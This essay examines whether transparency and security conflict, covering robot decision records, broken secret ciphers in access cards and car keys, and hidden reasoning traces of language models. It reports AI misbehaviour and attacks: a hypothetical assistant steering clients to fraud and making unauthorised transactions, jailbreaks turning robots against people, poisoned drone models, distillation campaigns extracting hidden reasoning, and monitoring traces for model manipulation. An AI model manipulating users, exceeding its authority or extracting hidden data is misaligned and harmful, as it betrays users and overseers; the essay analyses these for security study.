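# Transparency and security in AI systems: are they opposed, and does a robot body change the answer?

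## The assumed conflict and the argument from embodied AI

People who build AI systems face two demands that seem to conflict. Regulators, customers and accident investigators want to know how a system works and what it did. Security staff want to keep much of the same information from potential attackers. They reason that someone who knows how a system works can break it more easily. Whether they are right matters more as AI moves into robots, drones and cars, where a successful attack can injure someone.

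Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) describe the assumed conflict between transparency and security in *Implementing Responsible AI*, which catalogues ten interactions between principles of AI ethics, drawn from existing literature rather than new experiments. In the last entry, they write that details such as a neural network's architecture, training procedure and training data can help people design targeted attacks that make the system malfunction. The same details can help someone identify the individuals whose data was used in training.

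Adversarial attacks, which alter an input so that a model misreads it, are the clearest example of how transparency can help attackers. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's type and inner characteristics and can design the altered input around them. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows none of this and has to send the model inputs and draw inferences from its outputs. Each detail that a developer publishes reduces the amount of probing some attackers have to do.

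Sanderson and colleagues then question the conclusion. They write that opaque systems look harder to exploit only "on the surface", and they compare the idea with security by obscurity, which means relying on the secrecy of a design as a main protection. Security researchers have distrusted that approach since the nineteenth century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. To support the surface view, Sanderson and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Papernot and colleagues, which is an odd choice because it covers practical attacks against models that the attacker cannot see inside. As a compromise, they suggest partial transparency for trusted parties, with more access for those who have earned more trust. They do not measure how much attackers gain from a given detail, or how much defenders lose without it.

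Later papers repeat the assumption more often than they test it. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give it one sentence in a list of tensions, saying that transparency that helps with debugging might also reveal a model's vulnerabilities. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, compare the debate over AI transparency with the older one in computer security and find common themes in the arguments against openness. Farooq and Iqbal (2025), in *Towards Transparent Ethical AI*, favour transparency but warn that detailed explanations of a robot's decisions could help malicious actors manipulate it. They cite a source for this warning but give no case of it happening.

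Sanderson and colleagues are worried about blueprints. Farooq and Iqbal are worried about accounts of conduct. Both use the word transparency.

### What the terms cover

Transparency, broadly defined, means making information about a system available to people outside the team that built or runs it. Sanderson and colleagues define it more narrowly, as either disclosing details of the algorithm, datasets, training and measured performance, or telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Neither of these narrower definitions includes an account of what a particular machine did at a particular time. A statement about transparency and security therefore means little unless the speaker specifies what is disclosed, to whom and when.

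Security is a system's ability to keep working as intended when someone is trying to make it fail or misuse it. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether or not anyone intends it. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If noise on the line garbles the message, Bob can notice by using a checksum, a short number that Alice computes from the text. But the checksum doesn't protect against an eavesdropper who rewrites the message and computes a new one. For Bob to detect that change, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may behave well in ordinary traffic and still be open to remote hacking.

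Lin and colleagues use "safety" only for unintended harm. The wider definition, which includes deliberate harm, works better for robots because a hijacked robot that knocks someone down is both unsafe and insecure. But claims about safety and security still need separate evidence. A log that helps engineers correct a bad braking rule improves safety, but it improves security only if it also helps someone prevent, notice or recover from an attack. Writers on open robotics often fail to distinguish the two.

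### Four things a developer can disclose

A developer who has decided to be open must still decide what to disclose in at least four categories. The first is design and code, which includes the architecture, source code, training procedure and interfaces between parts. The second is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model, copy it and study it for as long as they like. The third is known flaws, some of which may not have been fixed yet. The fourth is decision records, which are time-stamped accounts of what a system sensed, concluded and did, and, where available, why.

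For each of these the developer has to settle who receives the information, when, and in what detail.

An invented case in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) shows how much it matters who receives information about an AI system. A financial firm uses an AI assistant from an outside provider. Over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the documents the assistant consults, hostile instructions hidden in text it reads, a model update, or weak checks on the transaction tool. The provider holds the weights and training data and can test for poisoning. The firm holds logs, prompts and a trace of the assistant's actions, so it can replay much of what happened but cannot look inside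 the model. Unless the provider cooperates, an outside regulator sees only inputs and outputs. It has to reason from a stand-in model, and its conclusion will carry less weight. Dehghantanha and Homayoun tie these differences to what an investigator can obtain, not to who the investigator is, so a regulator who gets the logs can do what the firm can do.

Timing matters most for flaws. A published flaw is much less dangerous once owners have installed the repair, so in coordinated disclosure the finder tells the maker first and the public later. That sequence can't work for weights, because nobody can recall them once they are out. For records, the danger is delayed access. Much of the evidence inside a running AI system lasts only moments, and a provider's unannounced update can make an incident impossible to reproduce, so an investigator who gains access a month late may be examining a different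 system.

A record explains what happened only if it is detailed enough. *From Control Model to Program* (2020), which introduced a tool for investigating drone accidents, criticizes flight logs for recording only high-level control states and events and leaving out the execution of the control program. When the cause of a crash lies in that program, investigators often cannot find it, even with the log.

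A maker can agree to one kind of disclosure without agreeing to another. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse robot that detects a worker 1.5 metres away and stops. The record of this decision contains the chain from laser scan to action, an estimated collision risk of 0.70, and the conditions under which the robot would have slowed or carried on instead. Temel points out that an auditor can compare all this with the safety specification without the weights or the training data. The maker can therefore show the auditor the record and keep the model private. Publishing the weights, on the other hand, would not reveal what the robot detected before it stopped. Neither disclosure would tell the warehouse's owner about an unrepaired security flaw in the robot's wireless link.

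### The argument from embodied AI

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot, drone or car. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) concede in *Embodied AI*, a survey of risks and policies, that the term is partly marketing, meant to distinguish recent products from older robotics. Some advocates of open robotics think that disclosure protects such machines, contrary to the usual worry that it makes them less secure. Three recent texts supply much of the material for this view, but none contains the whole argument.

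The most direct argument is Palma's *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026), published by Hugging Face, where Palma works. The company publishes open AI models and a robotics library called LeRobot. Palma holds that secrecy mostly leaves defenders less informed, because bad actors experiment without permission while researchers, regulators and auditors have to judge systems they cannot see. The essay's main precedent is cryptography, where published algorithms that anyone could attack prevailed over closed ones. Palma asks for open code, models and datasets, but does not discuss records of individual decisions. The essay's title also refers to safety, which is not quite the same as security.

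Liphardt (2025), in *How do you trust a robot you've never met?*, comes closer to discussing records. Liphardt founded OpenMind, a startup that builds an open-source operating system for robots, and worries that an intruder could use a household robot to open the front door from inside, or that someone could turn a delivery robot against its recipient. OpenMind's robots download their basic rules at start-up from Ethereum, a public blockchain, so that anyone can check them. The robots' AI modules exchange messages in plain language, which the company logs for people to audit. But Liphardt argues for the logs as a basis for trust, saying that an owner should be able to ask why the robot dropped the tomato and get an answer that makes sense. Liphardt does not argue that the logs would stop or expose a hijacker.

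Both writers work for organisations that promote open robotics and would benefit if buyers and regulators preferred it. This is a reason to check their premises carefully, but not to assume they are wrong.

Temel's paper is the most specific about records but does not address attackers. Every failure in the simulation is accidental: a sensor drops out, a log write fails, or a rationale is cut short. Temel calls the resulting records immutable but describes no mechanism to stop an intruder from changing them.

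With gaps filled in from research on accident investigation, the argument has five premises.

1. Robots can do physical harm, so each incident is costly to repeat. Liphardt and Perlo and colleagues describe the harm; the point about repetition is a reconstruction.
2. Without records, a hijacked robot and a faulty one look alike. Researchers on drones and power systems supply this.
3. Downloaded code does not supply hardware. This is Palma's point.
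4. A robot's record describes events more than it reveals a model that someone could copy. This is a reconstruction, with partial support from Temel.
5. A robot's acts leave witnesses whom its maker does not control. This too is a reconstruction.

Defenders would have a strong reason to want records if incidents were costly and their causes ambiguous. Attackers would gain little from seeing those records if hardware is scarce and the records are hard to copy from. Witnesses would make a false record easier to catch.

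The risk of physical harm is hard to dispute. Perlo and colleagues report that tricks for getting a chatbot past its safety rules also work on robots that run on language models, and that the results could include deliberate collisions with people. The argument adds that a company whose robot has broken a child's arm needs to learn as much as possible from that first case, because it cannot wait for a second. A software company can sometimes let a fault recur many times while its engineers collect data. The difference is one of degree, since software failures can also be ruinous.

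The claim that hijacking and malfunction look alike has the best evidence. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik et al., 2026) describes a military drone that keeps training its target-following model in flight. The enemy puts a marker on its tanks, and the drone gradually learns to follow the marker. When the enemy removes the marker, the drone loses its target and hovers, which makes it easy to capture. Ground station staff have an outdated copy of the model from before take-off and telemetry that shows no hardware fault. Bad conditions, a malfunction or sabotage could each explain this evidence.

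FIRA, the tool that Huang and colleagues built for this situation, sends telemetry and some of the model's changed weights back over a narrow radio link during the flight. After a crash, investigators use both to rebuild the path from camera to motors. In 48 simulated crashes caused by a poisoned model, FIRA traced the crash to the model with 95.8% accuracy. That figure alone does not show how often it would attribute an accidental crash to an attacker. Huang and colleagues also assume a secure radio channel and do not consider attackers who change log files, which is one of the first things a competent hijacker would try.

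Faults and cyberattacks are also hard to tell apart outside robotics. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, studied electricity systems with many small generators, such as rooftop solar panels. Methods that use only physical measurements do not reliably separate faults from attacks, because real signals are noisy and examples of failure are few. Industry analysts therefore combine the measurements with software logs and other program data by hand, which is slow. Operators who mistake an attack for a fault respond badly and leave the system more vulnerable than before. Records therefore matter for security as well as safety, because a defender who repairs the wrong thing leaves the attacker's way in open.

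*Who Watches the New Watchmen?* (2021), on drone forensics, has investigators first decide whether an incident was accidental or malicious. *RoboTed* (2020), a risk assessment for a hypothetical robot teddy bear, rates missing logs as a high risk because they would make an accident hard or impossible to investigate. It also rates hackers taking over the toy's sensors and controls as a high risk.

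Palma's premise about hardware is true, but it applies only to people who want to build a dangerous robot. Anyone can download LeRobot in seconds, but building a robot also takes motors, batteries, a factory and the skill to run one. Hugging Face draws a comparison with biosecurity, where Palma says the most effective controls apply at the physical step of synthesising genetic sequences, not at publication. The shortage of hardware doesn't stop a hijacker, who uses a robot that somebody else has already paid for. Janosik, whom Computer Weekly quotes on the security of embodied AI, adds that an attacker who compromises the shared systems behind a fleet may be able to influence many devices at once.

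The premise about copying rests on a contrast with language models. A chatbot's product is text, so a rival can train on its logs, whereas a robot's log mostly records where a person stood and where the machine stopped. Temel's auditor, who works without weights, fits this contrast. FIRA fits it less well because its record includes parts of the model. Huang and colleagues found that about 5% of the neuron groups, clusters of units that respond alike, were enough to detect the poisoning. Those groups are far from a working copy, but the result suggests that a record detailed enough to explain a machine that learns on the job will contain some of what the machine has learned.

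The premise also doesn't cover attackers who could use a record without wanting to copy anything. From Temel's example, an attacker could learn that the robot would have slowed instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2.0 metres away. That would help someone who wanted to paralyse a warehouse, which is the kind of manipulation Farooq and Iqbal have in mind. But the same person could learn the distance by walking up to the robot a few times.

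Incidents involving robots often have witnesses. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026), a news round-up, collects incidents from a stage in China, a shop in Russia and a laboratory with a security camera. Such footage is an independent record, meaning evidence from a source that the audited party does not control. It can contradict a false account of what a robot did, but does not necessarily show why the robot did it. One viral video shows a humanoid lashing out at workers, supposedly on its first day. Infobae reports that neither the model nor the cause is known, although the article opens by attributing such episodes to technical faults or programming errors. In the 2023 case at Tesla's factory in Texas, where a robot pinned an engineer, an official report attributed the incident to someone forgetting to switch off one of three robots.

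### Three claims of different strength

The claim that openness and security go together in robotics can mean any of three things, and evidence for a weaker version does not establish a stronger one.

The modest version of the claim is that disclosure does not always harm security. One example would be enough to establish this, if it showed that a particular recipient could have some piece of information at a particular time without helping attackers. Sanderson and colleagues come close to accepting this when they propose partial access for trusted parties.

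The claim that disclosing decision records raises security on balance is much bolder. Assessing it requires weighing what attackers learn from the records against the attacks that the records help defenders prevent, detect or recover from. The answer may also depend on who receives the records, since a log that helps an investigator could help a burglar if the maker posted it online.

The boldest claim is that records raise security because the system has a body. This could be false even if records do raise security. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's financial assistant has no body, and its misconduct is as hard to tell from sabotage as the drone's. If logs help secure such software as much as they help secure robots, the body does not explain the benefit. An advocate would have to compare systems with and without bodies and show that the difference in how much records help comes from something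 a body brings, such as physical harm, scarce hardware or bystanders with cameras.

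## Secret ciphers in access cards and car keys

Kerckhoffs's rule that only the key should need to stay secret was one of six requirements in *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), a work on ciphers that an army could use over the telegraph. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the rule to the maxim that the enemy knows the system.

Security should depend on the key alone because a key is easier to replace than a design. A key is a short string of digits that two parties share, and if a spy steals it, they can agree on another the same day. The design is in every machine, so if messages are safe only while it stays hidden, one captured machine forces the army to replace all of them. A maker who builds a single key into every unit, as the robot company Unitree later did, loses this advantage because that key is as hard to change as a design.

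Neither Kerckhoffs nor Shannon told designers to publish their ciphers. Governments keep many military ciphers secret, which is consistent with the rule as long as the ciphers would remain secure if exposed. Hall, Mundahl and Park concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the intuition behind secrecy is technically correct. If a company builds in the best available protections and then keeps them secret, an attacker has to work out how the system operates before looking for a flaw in it.

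They object to making obscurity the main protection. It gives owners false confidence, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it. It also weakens products over time, because outsiders can't look for faults and report them, and other designers can't learn which constructions failed. Hall and colleagues add a caveat from the security writer Bruce Schneier that open code is safer only if people study it and its developers fix bugs promptly. They also admit that much of their field's case for openness is folklore and institutional memory. Two products that depended on secret ciphers are better documented.

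### The MIFARE Classic card

The MIFARE Classic is a contactless card for doors and ticket gates. The card and the reader each prove by radio that they know the same secret key. Philips Semiconductors, which later became NXP, developed the card in the mid-1990s with its own cipher, CRYPTO1, and kept the cipher's design a trade secret. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) cites NXP figures showing that about 200 million of the cards were in use by 2008, roughly 85% of the contactless card market. London's Oyster card and the new Dutch public transport card were both MIFARE Classic cards.

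In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hackers' conference in Berlin that they had reconstructed the cipher by studying the chip's hardware, but they withheld some details. A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen used a different method, and by March 2008 it had recovered the whole design and made a working clone of an access card. The key was only 48 bits long, so the system had relied on the cipher staying secret. Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008) cites a Dutch technical report's estimate that anyone who knew the cipher could try every possible key in about nine hours on advanced equipment.

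The university disclosed the flaw in stages. It informed the Dutch government on Friday 7 March, and experts from the intelligence service confirmed the next day that the attack worked. It told NXP on Sunday and the company behind the Dutch transport card on Monday. On Wednesday a minister informed Parliament, and the university announced that the flaw existed but withheld the technical details until a conference in October. Building managers and passengers therefore learned in March that they should stop trusting the card, about a dozen years after it came on the market, and the announcement helped would-be cloners less than publishing the details would have.

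The card's cipher is part of its hardware and nobody can reprogram it, so Radboud University had no repair to offer the managers. It could only suggest keeping the card in a metal case when not in use and strengthening other checks at the door.

NXP went to court in July to stop the October paper. In DutchNews's *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008), NXP director Fred Rausch said the company wanted to prevent large-scale cloning and had not had time to take extra security measures. The court in Arnhem rejected the request on 18 July. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008), the judge found that the university had acted with due care and that any damage would come from NXP's production of a deficient chip, not from publication.

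That reasoning settles who is to blame, but not whether publication made cardholders safer. NXP reasonably told reporters that some customers would need months to change systems and others years. It had introduced a stronger card that year, but replacing the old one meant issuing new cards to millions of people. Makers also produced hardened versions of the old card that used the same cipher, and researchers broke those too in 2015.

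### The Megamos Crypto car key

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless a chip in the key identifies itself by radio. Megamos Crypto was one of the most common of these chips. Many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo cars had it, and its manufacturer claimed to have sold more than 100 million immobiliser chips, including other chip models. In cars with a start button instead of a mechanical key, the chip was the only thing stopping a thief from driving away.

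Verdult, Garcia and Ege say in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (2015) that they studied the cipher because local police had told them of unexplained car thefts. The police strongly suspected that the thieves were using electronic devices to bypass immobilisers. This does not establish that thieves had broken this cipher, but it was no longer much of a secret. The researchers recovered it from commercial key-programming software that had been online since 2009. According to a Guardian report quoted in Boing Boing's *At VW's request, English court censors Usenix Security presentation* (2013), they thought someone had probably obtained the algorithm by examining the chip under a microscope, at a cost of around £50,000.

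Some of the faults that Verdult and colleagues found came from how the chips were configured. Carmakers had programmed weak keys into some cars and left the memory of some chips unlocked. Makers could avoid these mistakes in new cars, and an owner with a suitable radio reader could lock the memory at home. But the researchers write that fixing the flaws in the cipher itself would take a complete redesign, which for a car already on the road means new electronics.

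The researchers say they notified the chip's manufacturer in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present the paper at a conference in Washington. (The Conversation's *Why there must be freedom to publish flaws and security vulnerabilities* dates the first approach to May.) Volkswagen, whose customers would bear the risk, heard only shortly before the conference, according to York University's case summary, *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*. The company asked them to remove the cipher from the paper. They refused, arguing that the public had a right to know about the weakness.

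In June 2013 the High Court in London granted a temporary injunction. Mr Justice Birss thought that Volkswagen or Thales, the company that had developed the algorithm, would probably win a claim for breach of confidence at trial. He recognised the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The researchers withdrew the paper, and the conference's organisers published it in August 2015.

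It is hard to see how a two-year delay could have protected those millions of cars, because cars already sold kept the old cipher. The delay did give makers time to choose better chips for new models. Owners of the existing cars had less information than a criminal who had the key-programming software and could reverse-engineer it. The public learned from press coverage of the injunction that something was wrong with the keys, a warning roughly like the Dutch announcement in 2008, but the court had withheld the part that other researchers could have checked.

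### What secrecy bought, and the open alternative

Both secrets lasted about twelve years. The MIFARE cipher dates from the mid-1990s and became public in December 2007. The earliest Megamos datasheet that Verdult and colleagues cite is from 1997, and the software that contained the cipher was online by 2009. Thieves have no reason to publish their methods, so nobody knows how many people privately broke either system in the meantime.

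Still, the secrecy probably helped. Verdult and colleagues write that immobilisers have been very effective at reducing car theft, so even a weak cipher seems to have stopped ordinary thieves while few people understood it. A £50,000 laboratory bill deters a joyrider, though perhaps not a gang that steals expensive cars to order. But one person can pay the bill and sell the result to everyone else. Verdult and colleagues observe that the first published attack often comes within weeks of somebody uncovering a secret cipher of this kind.

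The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took the opposite approach when it chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) between 1997 and 2000. NIST's competitions require a full public description of each candidate cipher. Cryptographers anywhere, including those with rival entries, can then attack the candidates over several rounds. Hall and colleagues describe such public testing as essential before wide deployment, even for companies that keep the rest of their product secret. A flaw found during the competition embarrasses the cipher's designers before customers depend on it, whereas the flaw in the MIFARE card was found after customers already had 200 million cards.

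The comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy. Card chips of the 1990s had little power to spare, and a designer working within those limits might have produced a weak cipher in public as well. AES also does not protect a car if its maker programs weak keys. But by the time of the Megamos paper, hardware limits no longer justified a weak cipher. Chips with AES were on sale, and Verdult and colleagues put the extra cost at no more than a dollar, in cars that could sell for over $50,000.

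### When openness helps both sides equally

Public competitions lead many skilled people to attack a cipher before anyone depends on it, but most software isn't tested this way. Critics of open source argue that publishing code helps attackers as much as defenders. Ross Anderson showed in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under certain assumptions, the two effects cancel exactly.

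The argument starts from a fact about testing large programs. Testers find the frequent bugs first, so each further hour removes less trouble than the one before. Suppose that a bug causes a failure at an average rate of ε per hour of testing. The chance that it is still undetected after *t* hours is e^(−εt). Suppose also that rare bugs are more numerous than common ones, with the number of bugs near any rate ε proportional to 1/ε. Adding up the contributions of all the surviving bugs gives the failure rate of the whole program:

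E(t) = ∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K/t

Here *K* measures the quality of the original code and is lower for better code. Doubling the total amount of testing makes a program half as likely to fail. Anderson applies the formula to security bugs, so E(t) becomes the rate at which an attacker can expect to find a way in.

Suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If only the attackers lack the code, their success rate falls to K/(λt). But if the defenders also tested without it, their t hours were only as effective as t/λ hours of testing with the code. The attackers' success rate is then K/(λ × t/λ), which is K/t again.

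Suppose *K* is 1 and the defenders test for 10,000 hours. Anderson's 2005 restatement, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems, so this example uses 5.

| Defenders tested | Attackers search | Attackers' average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| with the code | with the code | 10,000 hours |
| with the code | without it | 50,000 hours |
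| without the code | without it | 10,000 hours |
| without the code | with it | 2,000 hours |

A company that keeps its code private hopes to be in the second row. Anderson's reply is that it rarely stays there. A few dozen employees may test a commercial product with the code in front of them, but then tens of thousands of outside testers try it without the code, and their hours soon dominate the total. The last row is not one of Anderson's cases, though it follows from the same formula. It describes a design that leaks after most of its friendly testers have had to work blind, which is close to what happened to the two secret ciphers. (Their makers' own engineers knew the designs, of course, but there were few of them.)

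The result depends on strong assumptions, which Anderson lists in the later paper. There must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs must be independent of one another, testers must find them at random, and the maker must fix each one as soon as someone finds it. A cipher in a plastic card meets almost none of these conditions. It has only a handful of flaws, one is enough to break it, and the maker can't repair cards that people already carry.

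Anderson meant his theorem to direct attention to whatever makes open and closed systems differ in safety in practice. One such factor is a large number of rare bugs. If a system has a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average, an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours removes about a thousand bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is roughly one in a thousand.

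Anderson reports Eric Rescorla's conclusion that if flaws are that plentiful and unrelated, publishing and fixing one of them may do more harm than good. The patch makes machines hardly any safer, but publishing the flaw makes any machine without the patch trivial to attack.

However, flaws are often related, so finding one helps people find others. Rescorla's argument is much weaker in such cases. For about twenty years, banks had protected cash-machine PINs with specialised processors that few people outside the payment industry examined. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000 and soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. An early outside review might have found all of these related flaws before the banks came to depend on the processors.

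### Whether disclosure produces repairs

The theorem also assumes that makers fix the flaws they know about. Anderson had long experience of vendors who kept quiet about flaws and shipped fixes only when forced to, for example by television publicity. One vendor had nine months' notice before publication and spent the whole time arguing over which department was to blame.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested whether publicly disclosing a flaw makes vendors patch it faster. They compared how quickly vendors patched public and undisclosed flaws, using records from CERT/CC, a coordination centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors, and SecurityFocus, a website that published them. Disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

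Factors other than publicity also affected how quickly vendors responded. They responded faster to flaws that had gone through CERT/CC. Arora and colleagues think this may be because the centre had closer contacts with vendors and its analysis was valuable. Open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones, and both patched severe flaws faster.

These figures are observational, and the flaws people publish at once may differ from those they report privately. The data are also old, covering 2001 to 2003 according to Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted them. More importantly, the result is about when vendors release patches, and a patch protects nobody until somebody installs it. Anderson noted in 2005 that most network attacks used flaws that were already public and had patches available. Releasing those patches a month sooner made no difference to the victims, but publishing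 the flaws may well have helped the attackers.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) asks how computer experts can believe that there is no security through obscurity while military officers believe that loose lips sink ships. To explain this, Swire rates each disclosure on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing the code of a widely used program may help defenders a great deal and attackers little, while publishing a convoy's route does the reverse. Some disclosures help both sides a lot, and Swire treats these as a problem of sharing information with the right people.

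How well secrecy works depends largely on whether attackers can try again. A hidden trap works well against the first soldiers to reach it, but less well once survivors have described it to others. Attackers can easily test mass-market software and encryption algorithms again and again, so secrecy doesn't protect these products for long. It also matters who the defenders are. An army can brief its troops in private and order them to change their defences, but a public announcement may be the only way to reach thousands of strangers who have no commander.

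The case for disclosure fits MIFARE well on these grounds. Anyone could buy a card and experiment with it, and the people who needed a warning ran offices and train stations all over the world. They could respond by posting a guard or ordering different cards. Attackers could experiment just as freely with Megamos, but a typical car owner who read the paper could do little except buy a steering lock. That makes the judge's caution easier to understand, even though the cipher was already in commercial software.

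Swire's ratings are only "high" or "low", as Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out, so his model cannot settle close cases. But it narrows the general argument about openness to whether a particular disclosure helps defenders find and repair faults more than it helps attackers exploit them. For a robot or an AI model, as for a car key, the answer depends partly on whether anyone can still change the product after it has been sold.

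## Language models whose weights and reasoning are kept private

The developer of a language model can choose whether to keep control of the model after release. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can replace a faulty model for every customer at once, without anyone installing a patch. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of models such as Kimi K3, so it can't change or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

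### What private weights protect

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, whereas the cipher in a MIFARE card is fixed. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a pathogen, and often add filters that check inputs and outputs. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* explains why neither protection is reliable once the weights are public. A bad actor can run the model without the filters, so any safeguard has to be in the weights, where further training can weaken it.

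A developer who keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, close accounts and tighten the filters. This is a better argument for secrecy than the makers of the MIFARE card had, because their secrecy hid a weak design and a stronger cipher would have made it unnecessary. Kerckhoffs wanted systems that stay safe even after an enemy captures one, but nobody has yet shown how to build a highly capable language model that does.

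Private weights make incidents harder to analyze. An investigator can rerun the version that failed only if the developer has kept it and grants access.

### Why developers hide the reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes a long text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. In this text the model tries an approach, identifies mistakes and changes course. The trace is the closest thing a language model has to a decision record. OpenAI showed customers only a model-written summary of it.

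OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains the company's decision to hide the model's reasoning trace from users. OpenAI wanted to monitor the trace for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. For that to work, the model had to express its thoughts freely, so OpenAI could not train the trace to comply with its policies. It also did not want to show users an "unaligned" trace directly. It listed competitive advantage among the other factors and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

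The monitoring argument does not by itself require secrecy, because a company can show a model's reasoning traces without training the model to change them. The argument depends on a further step, perhaps that publishing embarrassing traces would push the company to train the model to produce better-looking ones. That step is plausible, but OpenAI did not spell it out.

The commercial reason is easier to follow. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) interpreted it as OpenAI not wanting other companies to train on reasoning it had paid to develop. Willison, who builds software on language models, disliked customers paying for reasoning text they could not inspect and called the policy a big step backwards.

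OpenAI began to show more detailed summaries of o3-mini's reasoning in February 2025 but still withheld the raw text, according to Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic's *Extended thinking* says the summaries are for "preventing misuse". Anthropic now tells customers that they never see the raw chain of thought, and many of its models leave out even the summary unless the customer asks for it.

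OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sometimes send the full reasoning trace to the customer's computer in encrypted form. The customer's software sends it back with the next request, so the developer doesn't have to store it. Developers of open-weight models can't keep the trace secret, because whoever runs the model produces the trace on their own machine.

### What a rival can learn from the output

Distillation means prompting one model to generate outputs that can be used to train another, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. Toner describes this as a breach of the terms of service, which are a contract.

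The most detailed public account of such copying is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

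Some of the exchanges targeted Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek collected step-by-step explanations that Claude wrote on request, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. But MiniMax, which accounted for about four-fifths of the traffic, targeted Claude's coding and use of software tools. A company can't hide that output from customers, because they are paying for it.

Hiding the trace therefore protects only what the trace adds to the visible output. OpenAI measured this in an internal study described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026). It trained two versions of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One learned from the exact traces, and the other from the answers, reasoning summaries and tool-use records that a customer normally sees.

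OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after the first round of training, the student model with the exact traces usually did better than the one that learned from summaries. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the most computing power OpenAI tested, and fell behind with less. OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces may limit the spread of skills useful for cyberattacks. The study is the closest available estimate of how much publishing a model's decision records harms security, and the effect looks real but modest.

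Competitors seem to value hidden reasoning traces. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that more than 4,000 users sent OpenAI 16,000 requests that tried to extract hidden reasoning over two days in July 2026. OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. Moonshot denied that month that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. According to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, academic researchers found that Kimi K3 sometimes produced text strikingly similar to the hidden traces of Claude and GPT models, but said this could not establish that distillation was the cause.

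Both companies also argue that distillation endangers the public, because a copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. This is likely, since training a copy on millions of coding answers teaches it to code, but it learns to refuse dangerous requests only if the rival trains it to. The argument also serves the companies' commercial interests. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defends distillation as an important part of how open source works and has warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage.

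### What secrecy prevents outsiders from checking

Hidden reasoning has already exposed secrets belonging to customers who could not read it. The researchers who examined Kimi K3 had found a way to recover encrypted traces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. They used it on 6,708 logs that people had posted online, mostly from AI agents, and recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning. Raymond (2026), in *AIの"秘密の思考"が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, reports that real users' logs contained 33 passwords, 62 API keys (which programs use as passwords) and 24 access tokens. In some cases the user had deleted the secret from the visible conversation, but a copy remained in the encrypted part. A user who could read the trace could have deleted that copy too.

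Secrecy also hinders official testers. The UK's AI Security Institute had access to raw traces from OpenAI's models, but for a time OpenAI asked it to process them only with the company's own models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

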